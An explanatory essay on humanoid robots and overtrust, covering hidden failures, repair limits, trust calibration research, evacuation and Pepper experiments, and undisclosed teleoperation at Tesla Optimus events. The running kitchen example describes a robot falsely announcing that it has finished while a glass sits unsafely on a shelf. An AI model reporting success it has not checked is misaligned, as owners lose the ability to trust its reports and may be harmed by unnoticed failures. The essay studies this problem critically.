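# Humanoid robots that look more competent than they are: overtrust, hidden failures and unclear repair limits

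## What is meant by hidden failure, overtrust and a repair limit

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually a head, a torso and two arms, on legs or wheels. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) names Tesla, Figure and 1X among the companies developing robots for homes and workplaces. People guess at a robot's abilities from its appearance, often before they have seen it do anything, and hands, a face and a friendly voice encourage them to overestimate it. Overestimating a robot can do harm when it gets something wrong and nobody notices.

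Suppose someone tells a home humanoid to clear the table after dinner. It carries the plates to the kitchen. When it lifts a wine glass, one finger slips because the tendon (the cable that pulls the finger closed) is worn. The glass turns in the hand, and the robot leaves it on a cupboard shelf with part of its base over the edge. The robot then says it has finished. The person is in the next room and sees no reason to check.

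Tendon wear is normal in this kind of robot. On its order page for *NEO*, a home humanoid that buyers in the United States can reserve, 1X rates the tendon drives for 2,000,000 load cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, and lists a one-day service replacement. Hard use can therefore shorten a tendon's life by a factor of twenty.

### Fault, error state and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. In the kitchen accident, the worn tendon is the fault. The weak grip is the error, because with it the robot can no longer do what the task needs. The failure is that the glass is not safely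 put away.

A fault can exist without causing an error, and an error can occur without leading to a failure. The tendon may have been worn for weeks while the robot carried napkins and spoons. A fault that has not yet produced an error is called dormant. Gripping a smooth, wet glass activates it. The other fingers may still hold the glass, because unplanned spare capacity can stop an error from becoming a failure. The robot can therefore work successfully every evening for a month while one of its fingers is giving way.

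The fault can be perceptual as well as mechanical. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives an example in which an overexposed camera image makes the robot's vision miss a white glue bottle, so the robot cannot tell its human partner that the bottle is there.

Deciding whether something counts as a failure can take some judgement. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, and they accept that a service can match its written specification and still be unacceptable. The robot followed its instruction literally, since the table is clear, but few households would call that a success. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a wider definition that also includes behaviour that only looks wrong to the user, so a cautious pause may count. That definition is sensible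 for studying how people react to robots, but it helps less with the glass on the shelf, because nothing looked wrong.

### The parts of a home humanoid

The robot's voice gave no clue to the state of its hand, and the reason lies in how companies build these machines.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a company announcement of January 2026, lists a humanoid's sensor inputs as cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and readings from the joints. A learned program called a policy turns these inputs, often together with a spoken or written instruction, into movements. A policy built on a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

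Figure divides control of the robot among three systems that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction and orders the steps. System 1 converts System 2's output into target positions for the joints 200 times a second. System 0 runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the body balanced while the arms work. Figure's earlier announcement, *Helix*, explains the split by saying that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while movement policies are fast but not general. Other developers have similar designs, and *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) describes pairing a slow system with a fast one as well established.

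A separate system can also handle conversation. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes a language model, running outside the robot, that talks with the user and extracts the user's goal. A second program converts the goal into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it to Redwood, the much smaller onboard model that moves the body. 1X does not describe a path from movement back to speech, though one may exist. The company's order page also lists the language model that converses and the Redwood model that does chores as separate items.

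A robot's fluent speech is not evidence of manual skill, because the words "I have finished" and the grip on the glass may come from two models that learned from different data and run on different computers. This holds fairly well even when one large model handles both the instruction and the movement. According to *DASH*, the developers of GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoids, trained its movement part while keeping its language model frozen, so its language ability did not come from learning to use hands.

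A robot also needs a way to judge its own progress, which a policy does not automatically provide. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) argues that understanding a scene and predicting the next action are not enough for long physical tasks, and its design adds a separate five-billion-parameter model to predict how the task will develop and evaluate it. A robot without something similar may have a poor basis for reporting that it has finished a task.

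A person may also be helping to control the robot. 1X offers a mode in which a staff member remotely supervises the robot through tasks it has not learned, and owners can steer it themselves with a virtual-reality headset. Controlling a robot's body from a distance is called teleoperation. If an operator guided the robot this way as it carried the plates smoothly to the kitchen, the household learns little about what the policy can do with a glass.

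### Overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its actual ability in that task and situation justifies. Whether the person in the next room overtrusts the robot therefore depends on how able the robot is. Staying in the chair is reasonable if the robot misplaces one glass in ten thousand, but not if it misplaces one in five.

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, the standard account of the subject, treats trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. Someone may trust a robot but not use it because they have no time to start it up, and experiments have found that people may do what a robot asks even when they doubt it. Lee and See define overtrust as an attitude too, as trust that exceeds what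 the system can do. For safety, the behaviour matters at least as much, because doubting a robot does not prevent an accident if the person relies on it anyway.

*Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, cites a definition by Wagner and colleagues that is based on risk rather than ability. Under this definition, a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating how likely a mistake is, how serious its consequences would be, or both. This includes a case that simply comparing trust with skill would miss. A parent may know exactly how often the robot puts a glass in the wrong cupboard but forget that a toddler opens that cupboard. The definition above covers this case only through the words "and situation".

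Aroyo and colleagues also distinguish overtrust, which is actively crediting a machine with more than it can do, from complacency, which is ceasing to pay attention. Overtrust is also not simply a trait of trusting people. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

Lee and See's account is most useful for its three measures of how well trust fits ability. The first, calibration, is how closely the level of trust matches the level of ability. Suppose the robot puts away 80 of every 100 glasses safely, but its owner believes the figure is 95. If it handles ten glasses an evening, she expects an average of one bad placement every two evenings but gets two every evening. She overtrusts the robot by 15 percentage points. If she believed the figure was 60, she would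 distrust it by 20 points and would probably do work that it could do.

Resolution, the second measure, is how much a user's trust varies with the robot's ability. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at grasping 60% or 90% of the time. If that trust is 75%, the user is calibrated on average across the two cases, but overtrusts the robot by 15 points in the first and undertrusts it by 15 points in the second. A survey that reported only average trust would not show either error.

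Specificity, the third, is whether trust follows the right function and the right moment. A robot might successfully grasp cups 90% of the time and hand them to a person 50% of the time. An owner who has only watched it grasp, and expects 90% for both, lacks functional specificity. Trust lacks temporal specificity when it doesn't follow changes in the robot over time. If a new tendon gives 95 safe placements in 100 and a worn one gives 70, trust that stays at 95 is accurate at first but 25 points too high once the tendon has worn. Trust may even rise, because, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out, hardware can wear while confidence grows through uneventful use. They argue that the robot's design has to correct this by making such differences visible, which seems right because the owner can't see inside the finger.

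### Hidden failure

A hidden failure is one that the people who depend on the robot cannot tell from success, or cannot recognize in time. The glass over the edge of the shelf is an example. If the robot had fallen over in the hallway with a stack of plates, that would have been an open failure. It would have done more damage, but everyone in the house would have known at once that something needed doing.

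Dependability engineering makes a similar but not identical distinction. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signaled if the system detects it and gives a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. A fall in the hallway may be unsignaled and still obvious. A coloured light on the robot's head may signal a weak grip, but the failure stays hidden if nobody in the house knows what the colour means. A failure can also be hidden from one person and plain to another. Someone standing at the cupboard would see the glass, but a person in the next room cannot, nor can a remote operator whose camera view has moved on. Calling a failure hidden therefore only makes sense if we specify from whom and until when.

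Many hidden failures do no damage on their own, but they remove a layer of protection that people still rely on. Suppose a robot's finger slips on one glass in 100, and the touch sensor that should catch the slip misses one slip in 100. If the two failures are independent, an uncaught slip happens once in 10,000 glasses. If the sensor then stops working and no one notices, uncaught slips happen once in 100 glasses, while the household still behaves as though the rate were one in 10,000. Aircraft engineers schedule tests of parts such as fire detectors because a crew would not notice in normal flight that one had failed.

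A hidden failure is also different from deception, which requires someone who intends to create the false belief. In the kitchen there may be no such person. The speech model produced a sentence that fitted the conversation, perhaps without any information about the grip. Aroyo and colleagues define deception more broadly, arguing that it may be intentional or may simply follow from negligence, because designers know that people read human qualities into machines and ought to allow for it. They are right about the responsibility, but "negligence" already describes a company that never connected its touch sensors to its speech model, and that company should be distinguished from one that stages a video to mislead buyers. The same false sentence can become deception if the maker learns that the robot announces success without checking and decides to leave it that way.

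### Repair limits

Someone who discovers the glass still has to work out what to do about it. A repair limit is the point beyond which a given party cannot fix a failure or is not allowed to. The party may be the robot, a person nearby, a remote operator or a technician, and the limit usually differs for each. Finding the limit means asking whether the failure can still be fixed, who is allowed to fix it, and how anyone would know that it is fixed.

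Whether the failure can still be fixed depends partly on time. While the glass is turning in the hand, the robot can tighten its other fingers or set the glass down. The last moment when this can help is called the recoverability horizon. Once the glass is on the shelf, anyone who knows about the problem can push it back until it falls to the floor. None of these actions repairs the tendon, so the same fault could affect the next glass.

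Whether a failure can be repaired also depends on the available tools and help. Honig and Oron-Gilad report that Carlson and Murphy, who studied ground robots in rescue and military work, called a failure field-repairable if the tools that accompany the robot are enough to fix it. For most owners, a tendon that needs a service replacement is probably not field-repairable. Honig and Oron-Gilad also describe "socially recoverable" errors, drawing on Ross and colleagues, in which the robot can continue its plan if others nearby help. A robot could recover this way by asking its owner to move the glass. It must notice the problem before it can ask, so it cannot use this easiest form of repair when the failure is hidden from it.

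Permission to repair a robot is different from the ability to repair it. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish users, who receive a system's service, from administrators, who have the authority to modify and repair it, and they note that some authorised people lack competence. In a home, the owner may have the competence to tighten a cable but no permission to open the hand. A remote operator may be allowed to move the arm and put the glass somewhere better, but cannot replace a part from another city. The technician can replace the part, but perhaps only a day later, which may be too late to keep the glass in place.

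Then somebody has to establish that the repair worked. After a restart the hand may open and close normally in the air, because the fault in a worn tendon is dormant again when there is no load. A useful test would have the robot hold a wet glass for as long as the walk to the cupboard takes. Guessing from symptoms is less reliable. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which the link between a robot's symptoms and their cause was often unclear even to trained roboticists, and *Helping or watching it happen* observes that ordinary users must often infer causes and responsibility from the robot's visible behaviour alone. If the robot works again after a restart, the household still doesn't know what caused the failure or whether the cause is gone. Asking the robot whether its hand is mended may not help much, since the answer could come from the same speech model as its earlier announcement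 that the job was done.

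## How human likeness raises expectations, and when people trust too much

The worry that a humanoid's looks make people rely on it too much depends on four claims: people infer what a robot can do from how it looks and behaves, they overestimate it, they act on that estimate (for instance, by staying in the next room while the robot puts the glasses away), and they don't learn otherwise before something goes wrong. There is fairly good evidence that people act on what robots tell them, even against their own experience, but much thinner evidence that human likeness is the reason.

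### Reading ability from looks and manner

*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* argues that a robot's appearance makes a promise about its abilities and intelligence. Anyone who sees a Roomba, the disc-shaped vacuum cleaner from the roboticist's company iRobot, can tell that it cleans floors and will not climb stairs. It has a handle, so people expect to be able to pick it up, and they can. The Packbot, a military robot from the same company, runs on tracks like a small tank, so people expect it to cross rough ground. In 2011, Packbots drove up rubble-covered staircases in the wrecked reactor buildings at Fukushima.

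People guess correctly what both machines can do because the designers fitted each machine's shape to its job. They expect a humanoid to do a far wider range of tasks, since its two arms and two hands look suited to anything people do with theirs. Brooks warns designers against making a robot look more capable than it is. He is drawing on almost five decades of building and selling robots, which is useful experience but not experimental evidence. He expects customers to be disappointed, which is different from overtrust because a disappointed customer has already found out what the robot can't do.

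Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, explain why people make these guesses. A person who follows someone else's gaze is usually attending to the same thing and understands what the other person means. A robot can follow a gaze using a simple algorithm, without understanding anything. People also assume that someone with an advanced skill has the simpler skills it depends on in humans, along with others that usually accompany it. A human tutor would notice that a child was choking on a toy, but a robot that can tutor a child may not. A robot may also greet someone with "How are you?" and have no means of understanding the reply.

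Some of these inferences depend on particular features. Malle and colleagues report research in which people credited a robot with perceiving, learning, acting and communicating when it had a torso, arms and fingers, and with feelings and a sense of right and wrong when it had eyelashes, skin and clothes. If that is correct, a robot's hands should matter more than its face when someone decides whether to trust it with a wine glass.

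Malle and colleagues also think that many of these reactions are automatic, so telling people about a robot's limits may not help much. They cite a study in which researchers showed children how mechanical a robot was, and those children still treated it as socially as other children did. But reactions vary with people's expertise, personal style and loneliness. The chapter is a review that makes an argument, and it reports no new experiment.

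Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested appearance by itself and found a smaller effect than one might expect. They showed 180 people in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three robots, with 60 people per robot. The robots were Toyota's HSR, which has a single arm with a gripper; Nao, which looks moderately human; and Nadine, which looks very like a real woman. A public database scores their human likeness at 9.85, 45.92 and 96.95 out of 100.

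Everyone read the same text, which introduced the robot as an autonomous helper with household chores. Each participant then read descriptions of ten things the robot had done, drawn at random from a list of 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give. Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers. They called an answer anthropomorphic if it credited the robot with a human mental capacity, such as seeing creases in a shirt or wanting to look after someone's health. Answers that mentioned the robot's programming or sensors did not count as anthropomorphic.

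The share of anthropomorphic explanations was 64% for HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Its correlation with human likeness was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. Most of the tendency to explain the robots in human terms was therefore already present with the one-armed HSR. Kopecka and Such suggest that describing a robot as working autonomously around the house may have been enough to produce it. They also asked participants for three words describing the robot, and found no link between human likeness and words such as "intelligent" or "autonomous".

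The researchers call the study exploratory and did not correct for the many correlations they ran, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. The study also measured how much of a mind people thought the robot had, which is different from how much skill they thought it had. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left out chores such as making a bed, because HSR might look unable to do them. A human-looking body would probably have affected people's guesses most on those chores.

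One of the smaller findings was that the more human the robot looked, the less often people explained its behaviour by saying its user had asked for it. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may see a human-looking robot less as a tool and more as a social being, or may find it eerie and prefer not to talk to it. If owners do expect more initiative from such a robot at home, they might also expect it to notice a badly placed glass without a reminder, but the study did not ask about that.

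### Whether the guess is too high

To show that people overestimate a robot, researchers have to compare what people expect of it with what it can do. Kopecka and Such could not do this with pictures. Malle and colleagues give a reason to expect overestimates. A robot can have one skill without the others that always accompany it in people, so anyone who fills in the missing skills from human experience will credit the robot with too much. This argument is convincing for a humanoid whose speech and movements come from separate models. People may well also miss some abilities that a robot has and humans lack, but those mistakes are less likely to cause damage.

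People also expect too much of machines that look nothing like a person. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes a survey of parents about robotic exoskeletons for children who have difficulty moving. Most parents expected their children to use the device for risky activities such as running, jumping or climbing. The children were on average under nine years old, and 62% of the parents said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle any risky situation.

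People can also trust cars too much. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach describe a driver in China who hit a parked car while using Tesla's Autopilot, a system that required him to stay ready to take over. He said Tesla's promotion had led him to think he had bought a self-driving car. Other customers in China reported that sales staff had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do.

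A product's name and marketing can therefore raise expectations even if the product has no face or hands. This makes it hard to tell how much of the public's enthusiasm for humanoids comes from their human shape, because companies tend to present the human body, ambitious marketing and impressive videos together. Kopecka and Such avoided this problem by changing only the picture, and found a small difference.

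### Following a robot that has already made a mistake

Wagner and colleagues developed a theory of when people should rely on a robot. They define trust as the belief that another agent will reduce a risk one has taken. In the simplest case, the risk is

R = L × p

where L is the loss if the robot lets the person down and p is the probability that it will. People should rely on the robot if R is lower than the risk they are willing to accept. Someone who has just watched a robot get lost should give p a higher value. In a fire, L could be the person's life. The theory therefore predicts that people will not follow a guide robot out of a burning building after seeing it fail to find a meeting room.

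Robinette, Li and colleagues, including Wagner and Howard, tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

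In the conference room, the volunteers closed the door, completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke. It was now lit with red lights and used its white arms to point them to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

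Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people (93%) who had seen the robot make a mistake followed it or stood by it. All 13 who had seen no mistake followed it. Since the 27 include people who only stayed near the robot, the share who went where it pointed may be lower. The groups are also so small that 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 75%. The earlier mistakes may therefore have had some effect, but clearly not the large one that the theory predicted.

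The researchers got people to question the robot only by having it make obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Perhaps the volunteers didn't believe there was a fire. Some told the researchers they thought the danger was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds two more of the researchers' suggestions, that people were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. If people saw no real danger, L in the formula would be close to zero and following a bad guide would be harmless. This is a serious objection to using the 93% figure to estimate what people would do in a real fire. However, Wagner and colleagues found that people followed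 the robot whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic, so disbelief is probably not the whole explanation.

The robot's apparent authority could be just as important. It had an official title on its side and red emergency lights, and the researchers suspected that people came to see it as an authority figure. A visitor might reasonably assume that the building's operators had tested the robot before using it. Following it would then show trust in the operators more than in the robot's ability to navigate.

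Many of the volunteers may not have made a decision, since many said in the survey afterwards that they had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that this may not count as trust under their own definition, which requires the person to know that there is an alternative. They also doubt the answers of the 81% who said that following the robot meant they trusted it, since people may have inferred their trust from what they had just done. The distinction hardly matters for fire safety, because someone who walks the wrong way without seeing the sign is in as much danger as someone who considered both routes and chose badly.

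The same researchers had earlier found that mistakes did put people off, at least in simulations. They recruited people online to find their way through virtual mazes with the help of a guide robot. When they told participants that their character would survive only if it got out in time, a single bad performance by the robot cut the share who chose to follow it again by 50%. When only a one-dollar bonus was at stake, the share fell by 30%, although people said they trusted the robot less. Those who kept using a robot they distrusted considered it better than no guide at all.

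*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual experiment in which the robot offered to lead people all the way to an exit.

| What people had seen | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No earlier mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd running the other way | under 12% |

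The earlier mistake made a moderate difference by itself and a very large one when other people were visibly going somewhere else. This fits the idea that the volunteers in the smoky hallway followed the robot partly because they saw nothing else to follow. It is hard to say which setting is closer to a real fire, since nobody smells smoke in a simulation and people in a staged fire know they are in an experiment. The research group began building the simulations that *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes because participants knew the fire was staged and a more convincing hoax risked making someone panic.

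The guide robot in the fire experiment had pointing arms but was not humanoid, so people can trust a robot too much even when it does not look human. Nobody ran the same experiment with a humanoid, so it leaves open whether a human body makes overtrust worse. Malle and colleagues cite better evidence on this point, from studies in which people were more likely to take advice from humanoid robots, rely on them and comply with their requests than they were with mechanical robots.

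Other experiments suggest that a robot's physical presence has its own effect on whether people comply. Wagner and colleagues describe one in which people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when a robot next door gave the same instruction by video. In another, a robot asked people to let it into a locked university dormitory. Of the fifteen who thought it might be carrying a bomb, thirteen let it in anyway, though they can hardly have trusted it.

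### Whether experience corrects people in time

On most evenings, nothing will go wrong with a home robot. Ullrich and colleagues studied how this affects trust by asking 110 people to imagine a four-week safari holiday while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they chose between a day safari, with no way to phone home, and a boring drive to another village, where they could check that the cat had eaten and call for emergency help if it hadn't. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed on three consecutive days. The cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days.

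Trust rose quickly as the successes accumulated, and people checked less and less. The researchers also varied whether participants saw a demonstration of the robot's skill and whether they read other users' reports, but both had little or only temporary effect compared with participants' own experience. Ullrich and colleagues compare this reliance on experience to that of a mother who is sure that unboiled tap water is safe for babies because all four of her children survived, although she may just have been lucky.

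Three weeks without a failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. If the feeding robot fails on one day in 20, independently of other days, it has about a 34% chance (0.95^21) of going 21 days without a failure. The chance of at least one failure in the following week would still be 30%. Real faults are often not independent, since a worn tendon, for example, keeps slipping once it has started.

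Checking less may have been reasonable, since each check used up a day of the participants' holiday and it makes sense to check a robot less often as evidence of its reliability grows. Ullrich and colleagues treat using the robot as a sign of trust, but acknowledge that other things, such as habit, can produce the same behaviour. No real cat was at risk, and the study did not vary human likeness. It does show how people stop checking a robot after it has worked well for a while, and so miss a later failure.

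An owner who checks only some of a robot's work can overestimate its reliability for a long time. Suppose a robot puts away 80 of every 100 glasses safely, and its owner checks one glass in ten. She will find about two bad placements per 100 glasses. If she assumes the unchecked glasses were all fine, she will think the robot is 98% reliable. She could avoid this error by counting only the glasses she checked, but few people do. If she starts checking only one glass in 50 after a good month, the robot will seem to have improved to 99.6%.

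When people do see a robot's errors, their trust can fall quickly. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues studied this in face-to-face conversations with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, July 2026). According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 healthy men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made small sounds of agreement. The other half met a Pepper that followed the same script but stayed still. A hidden operator controlled the robot in both cases.

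Each man went through three rounds, which began with four minutes of casual conversation on a topic such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items. Pepper argued for one he had not picked. Next, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking. The researchers counted how often he changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. Pepper made no errors in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with bad logic and asked the man to repeat himself.

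The men reported much lower trust after the errors, whichever version they had met, and Pepper's influence on their decisions fell by more than half. These are the study's firmest results, and they contradict the simple claim that people excuse a charming robot's mistakes.

Topoglu and colleagues go further and conclude that expressiveness amplified the effects of the errors. The evidence in their summary is largely biological. The expressive robot produced stronger activity in the prefrontal cortex, part of which people use to reason about other minds, and a closer link between brain activity and the hormone oxytocin. It is less clear that trust itself fell further. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* claims that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. Drexel University makes a narrower claim, that trust fell with both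 versions but the drop affected people's decisions only with the expressive one. That could happen even if the drop was no larger.

The proposed explanation for the difference is exploratory. When the expressive Pepper made errors, a closer connection between two prefrontal regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. The researchers interpret oxytocin as a kind of warning signal, although people usually associate it with bonding. They did not find this chain with the still robot, but it would be easy to miss with around 25 men in each group. The errors also came at the end of a long session, when tiredness or boredom could have lowered trust too. Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses in which the order varied, and describe the resulting support for the hormone pattern as small.

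The study is also limited evidence about the effect of looks, because both groups met the same humanoid body and the experiment compared an expressive manner with a still one. All the participants were men, and they had nothing to lose by taking bad advice about a painting. An older study, reported in *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (Perlongo, 2016), points in the opposite direction. It suggested that users would trust an expressive assistive robot more even if it made mistakes. Some of the disagreement may come from what a robot does after a mistake, such as apologising.

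The Pepper result may be compatible with overtrust if people correct for the errors they notice. People notice when a robot interrupts them, but someone in the next room can't see that it has left a glass over the edge of a shelf. A friendly manner might then increase people's reliance on a robot while nothing seems wrong, but reduce their trust once they notice a failure. If so, an expressive robot with hidden failures would be especially risky, because its owner's trust would be high while she had no reason to question it.

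I think noticing is part of the answer, but the fire experiment shows that it cannot be all of it.

Most of the volunteers reported recognising the robot's earlier mistake but followed the robot anyway. To stop relying on a robot, people also have to see its error as relevant to what it is doing now and see another option. Pepper made its errors in the same kind of conversation in which it gave advice, and the men could ignore that advice without losing anything. In the fire, the robot's earlier mistake was in finding a meeting room, and many people did not know of a second way out. Similarly, an owner who sees her robot drop a spoon may not consider that it could also drop the wine glasses.

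Neither experiment varied whether people could see the errors, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would give an expressive robot and a still one the same error rate, hide half of the errors, and count how often participants went to check. If a friendly manner made people check less, that would be much better evidence against using one than the Pepper study provides. People might instead watch an engaging robot more closely and so catch more of its mistakes.

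### The cost of trusting too little

Trusting robots too little can also do harm. Ullrich and colleagues mention paper mill operators in the 1980s who did not want to trust automated controllers and so got no benefit from them. In an emergency, distrust can be deadly. Wagner notes that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. In his virtual experiment, some participants met robots that stood at fixed points and directed them from one to the next. Although these robots had made no mistakes and no crowd was running the other way, only 27% of those participants followed them, and the rest may have turned down useful help.

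The formula for risk also shows when caution is wasteful. If a glass costs $10 and the robot breaks one in five, the expected loss is $2 per glass, and a quick look at the shelf is worth the effort. If it breaks one in 10,000, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent, and an owner who still inspects every glass is doing much of the robot's job for almost no benefit. Checking becomes worthwhile again if a toddler can reach the shelf, because the possible loss is then far greater than $10. Distrust can also be dangerous, for example if a frail person climbs on a chair to put the glasses away because the robot once dropped a plate.

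Ullrich and colleagues point out that someone who assumes a machine is good at everything because it did one thing well may later decide it is useless because it failed at something else. Companies that exaggerate what their robots can do therefore risk encouraging both mistakes. Malle and colleagues worry that a few oversold products could cause serious harm, destroy people's trust and lead to rules that keep useful robots away from the public.

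Designing an evacuation robot so that people follow it quickly can also lead them to follow it when it is wrong. Wagner wants such robots to behave with authority, using emergency lights and forceful gestures, because people who hesitate in a fire may die. The same features probably helped persuade volunteers to follow a robot that had just lost its way. He therefore argues that nobody should deploy an evacuation robot until its developers have shown that it will do no harm, and he rejects the argument that an untested robot is better than none.

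## Remote operators whose skill is taken for the robot's

A hidden person controlled both the guide robot in the fire experiment and the Pepper that argued about paintings. This works because people tend to respond to the robot in front of them, regardless of who is controlling it. When a company uses a hidden operator in a public demonstration, the audience judges the robot by the operator's skill.

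### How someone controls a humanoid from another room

A remote operator usually wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's head cameras. 1X's operators use the Quest 3, a consumer model, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Sensors follow the operator's head and hands, and software turns each new position into targets for the robot's neck, arms and fingers. The robot reaches for a cup when the operator does, but the operator recognises the cup, chooses where to hold it and sees that the shelf is full.

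Remote operators have less information than someone standing in the kitchen. A hand controller can vibrate, but it can't convey the feel of a wet glass starting to turn. The video also reaches operators slightly late, and their commands take time to travel back. If the round trip takes 0.1 seconds and the operator needs another 0.2 seconds to react, a robot walking at 1.4 metres a second, the speed 1X gives for NEO, covers 42 centimetres before it responds to an obstacle.

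The same delay makes it impractical to balance a legged robot by hand. Once a robot starts to tip over, its lean grows roughly in proportion to

e^(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g)

where t is the time that has passed, h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds, so the lean becomes 2.7 times as large before the operator's correction arrives. A program on the robot therefore normally keeps it upright, as Figure's System 0 does, while the operator guides the arms. A spectator who admires a remote-controlled humanoid may be right about its walking and wrong about everything else.

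A chore done by a remote operator does show that the robot's body is capable of it, so if a person can fold a shirt through NEO's hands, the hands are good enough for shirts. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) makes a similar distinction between hardware and autonomy. It says NEO's newest hands can sense touch and control their force, but still need reliable autonomy before they are useful for everyday chores. A clumsy performance is harder to interpret, because the delay between the operator and the robot may be the cause.

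### Between full control and none

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Decides on and guides every arm and hand movement | Keeps its balance |
| Steering | Chooses a direction or the next step | Works out the movements |
| Takeover when stuck | Waits, and takes control if the policy can't continue | Everything until then |
| Full autonomy | Sets the task | Everything else |

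One robot can pass through several of these arrangements. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says its factory humanoid AIR starts every job under an operator's control. Its software learns from recordings of that work until AIR can do the task itself, typically within a month, and the operator then stays available for unfamiliar situations. Visitors in the first and sixth weeks might see the same movements, produced by an operator in the first week and usually by the software in the sixth.

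Takeover is the hardest arrangement to recognise from outside, because the operator may do nothing for an hour and then make the one decision the task depends on. Driverless cars use it too. *Behind the Curtain*, a Just Tech essay by a researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory, reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate that people in the Philippines step in when a car can't resolve a situation.

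Even without an operator, a robot may be following movements that an engineer programmed in advance rather than making its own decisions. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, building with Lego and picking grapes. *Wired* learned that engineers had programmed some of the robot's movements beforehand or controlled them remotely, according to *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). Realbotix, which makes humanoids for companionship and education, advertises that its products "are not remote-operated machines". If that is true, no stranger is answering through the robot, but a buyer still doesn't know how good its answers are.

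### Optimus at two Tesla events

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks, posed for photographs and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at the company's robotaxi event. People were apparently controlling some of them remotely, which Tesla had not advertised (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*). At least one robot's voice said that a human was assisting it and that it was not yet fully autonomous. Elon Musk did not mention this on stage, according to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that Tesla may have used operators because Musk's request for the robots to appear came late.

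It is therefore well established that Optimus had remote help that evening, but not how much of each robot's behaviour came from it. If the late request is the explanation, Tesla may not have planned to mislead anyone. Even so, a guest who didn't ask about remote control could easily have left thinking the robots were acting on their own. Serving drinks to strangers and joining in their games also takes quick social understanding, which is much more impressive in a robot than in the person controlling it.

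The evidence about the second event is much weaker. In early December 2025, Tesla showed Optimus at a Miami event called "Autonomy Visualized". In a video on Reddit, an Optimus handing out bottles of water knocks some off a desk, raises both hands towards its head and falls backwards. Some people online thought the gesture looked like a person taking off a headset.

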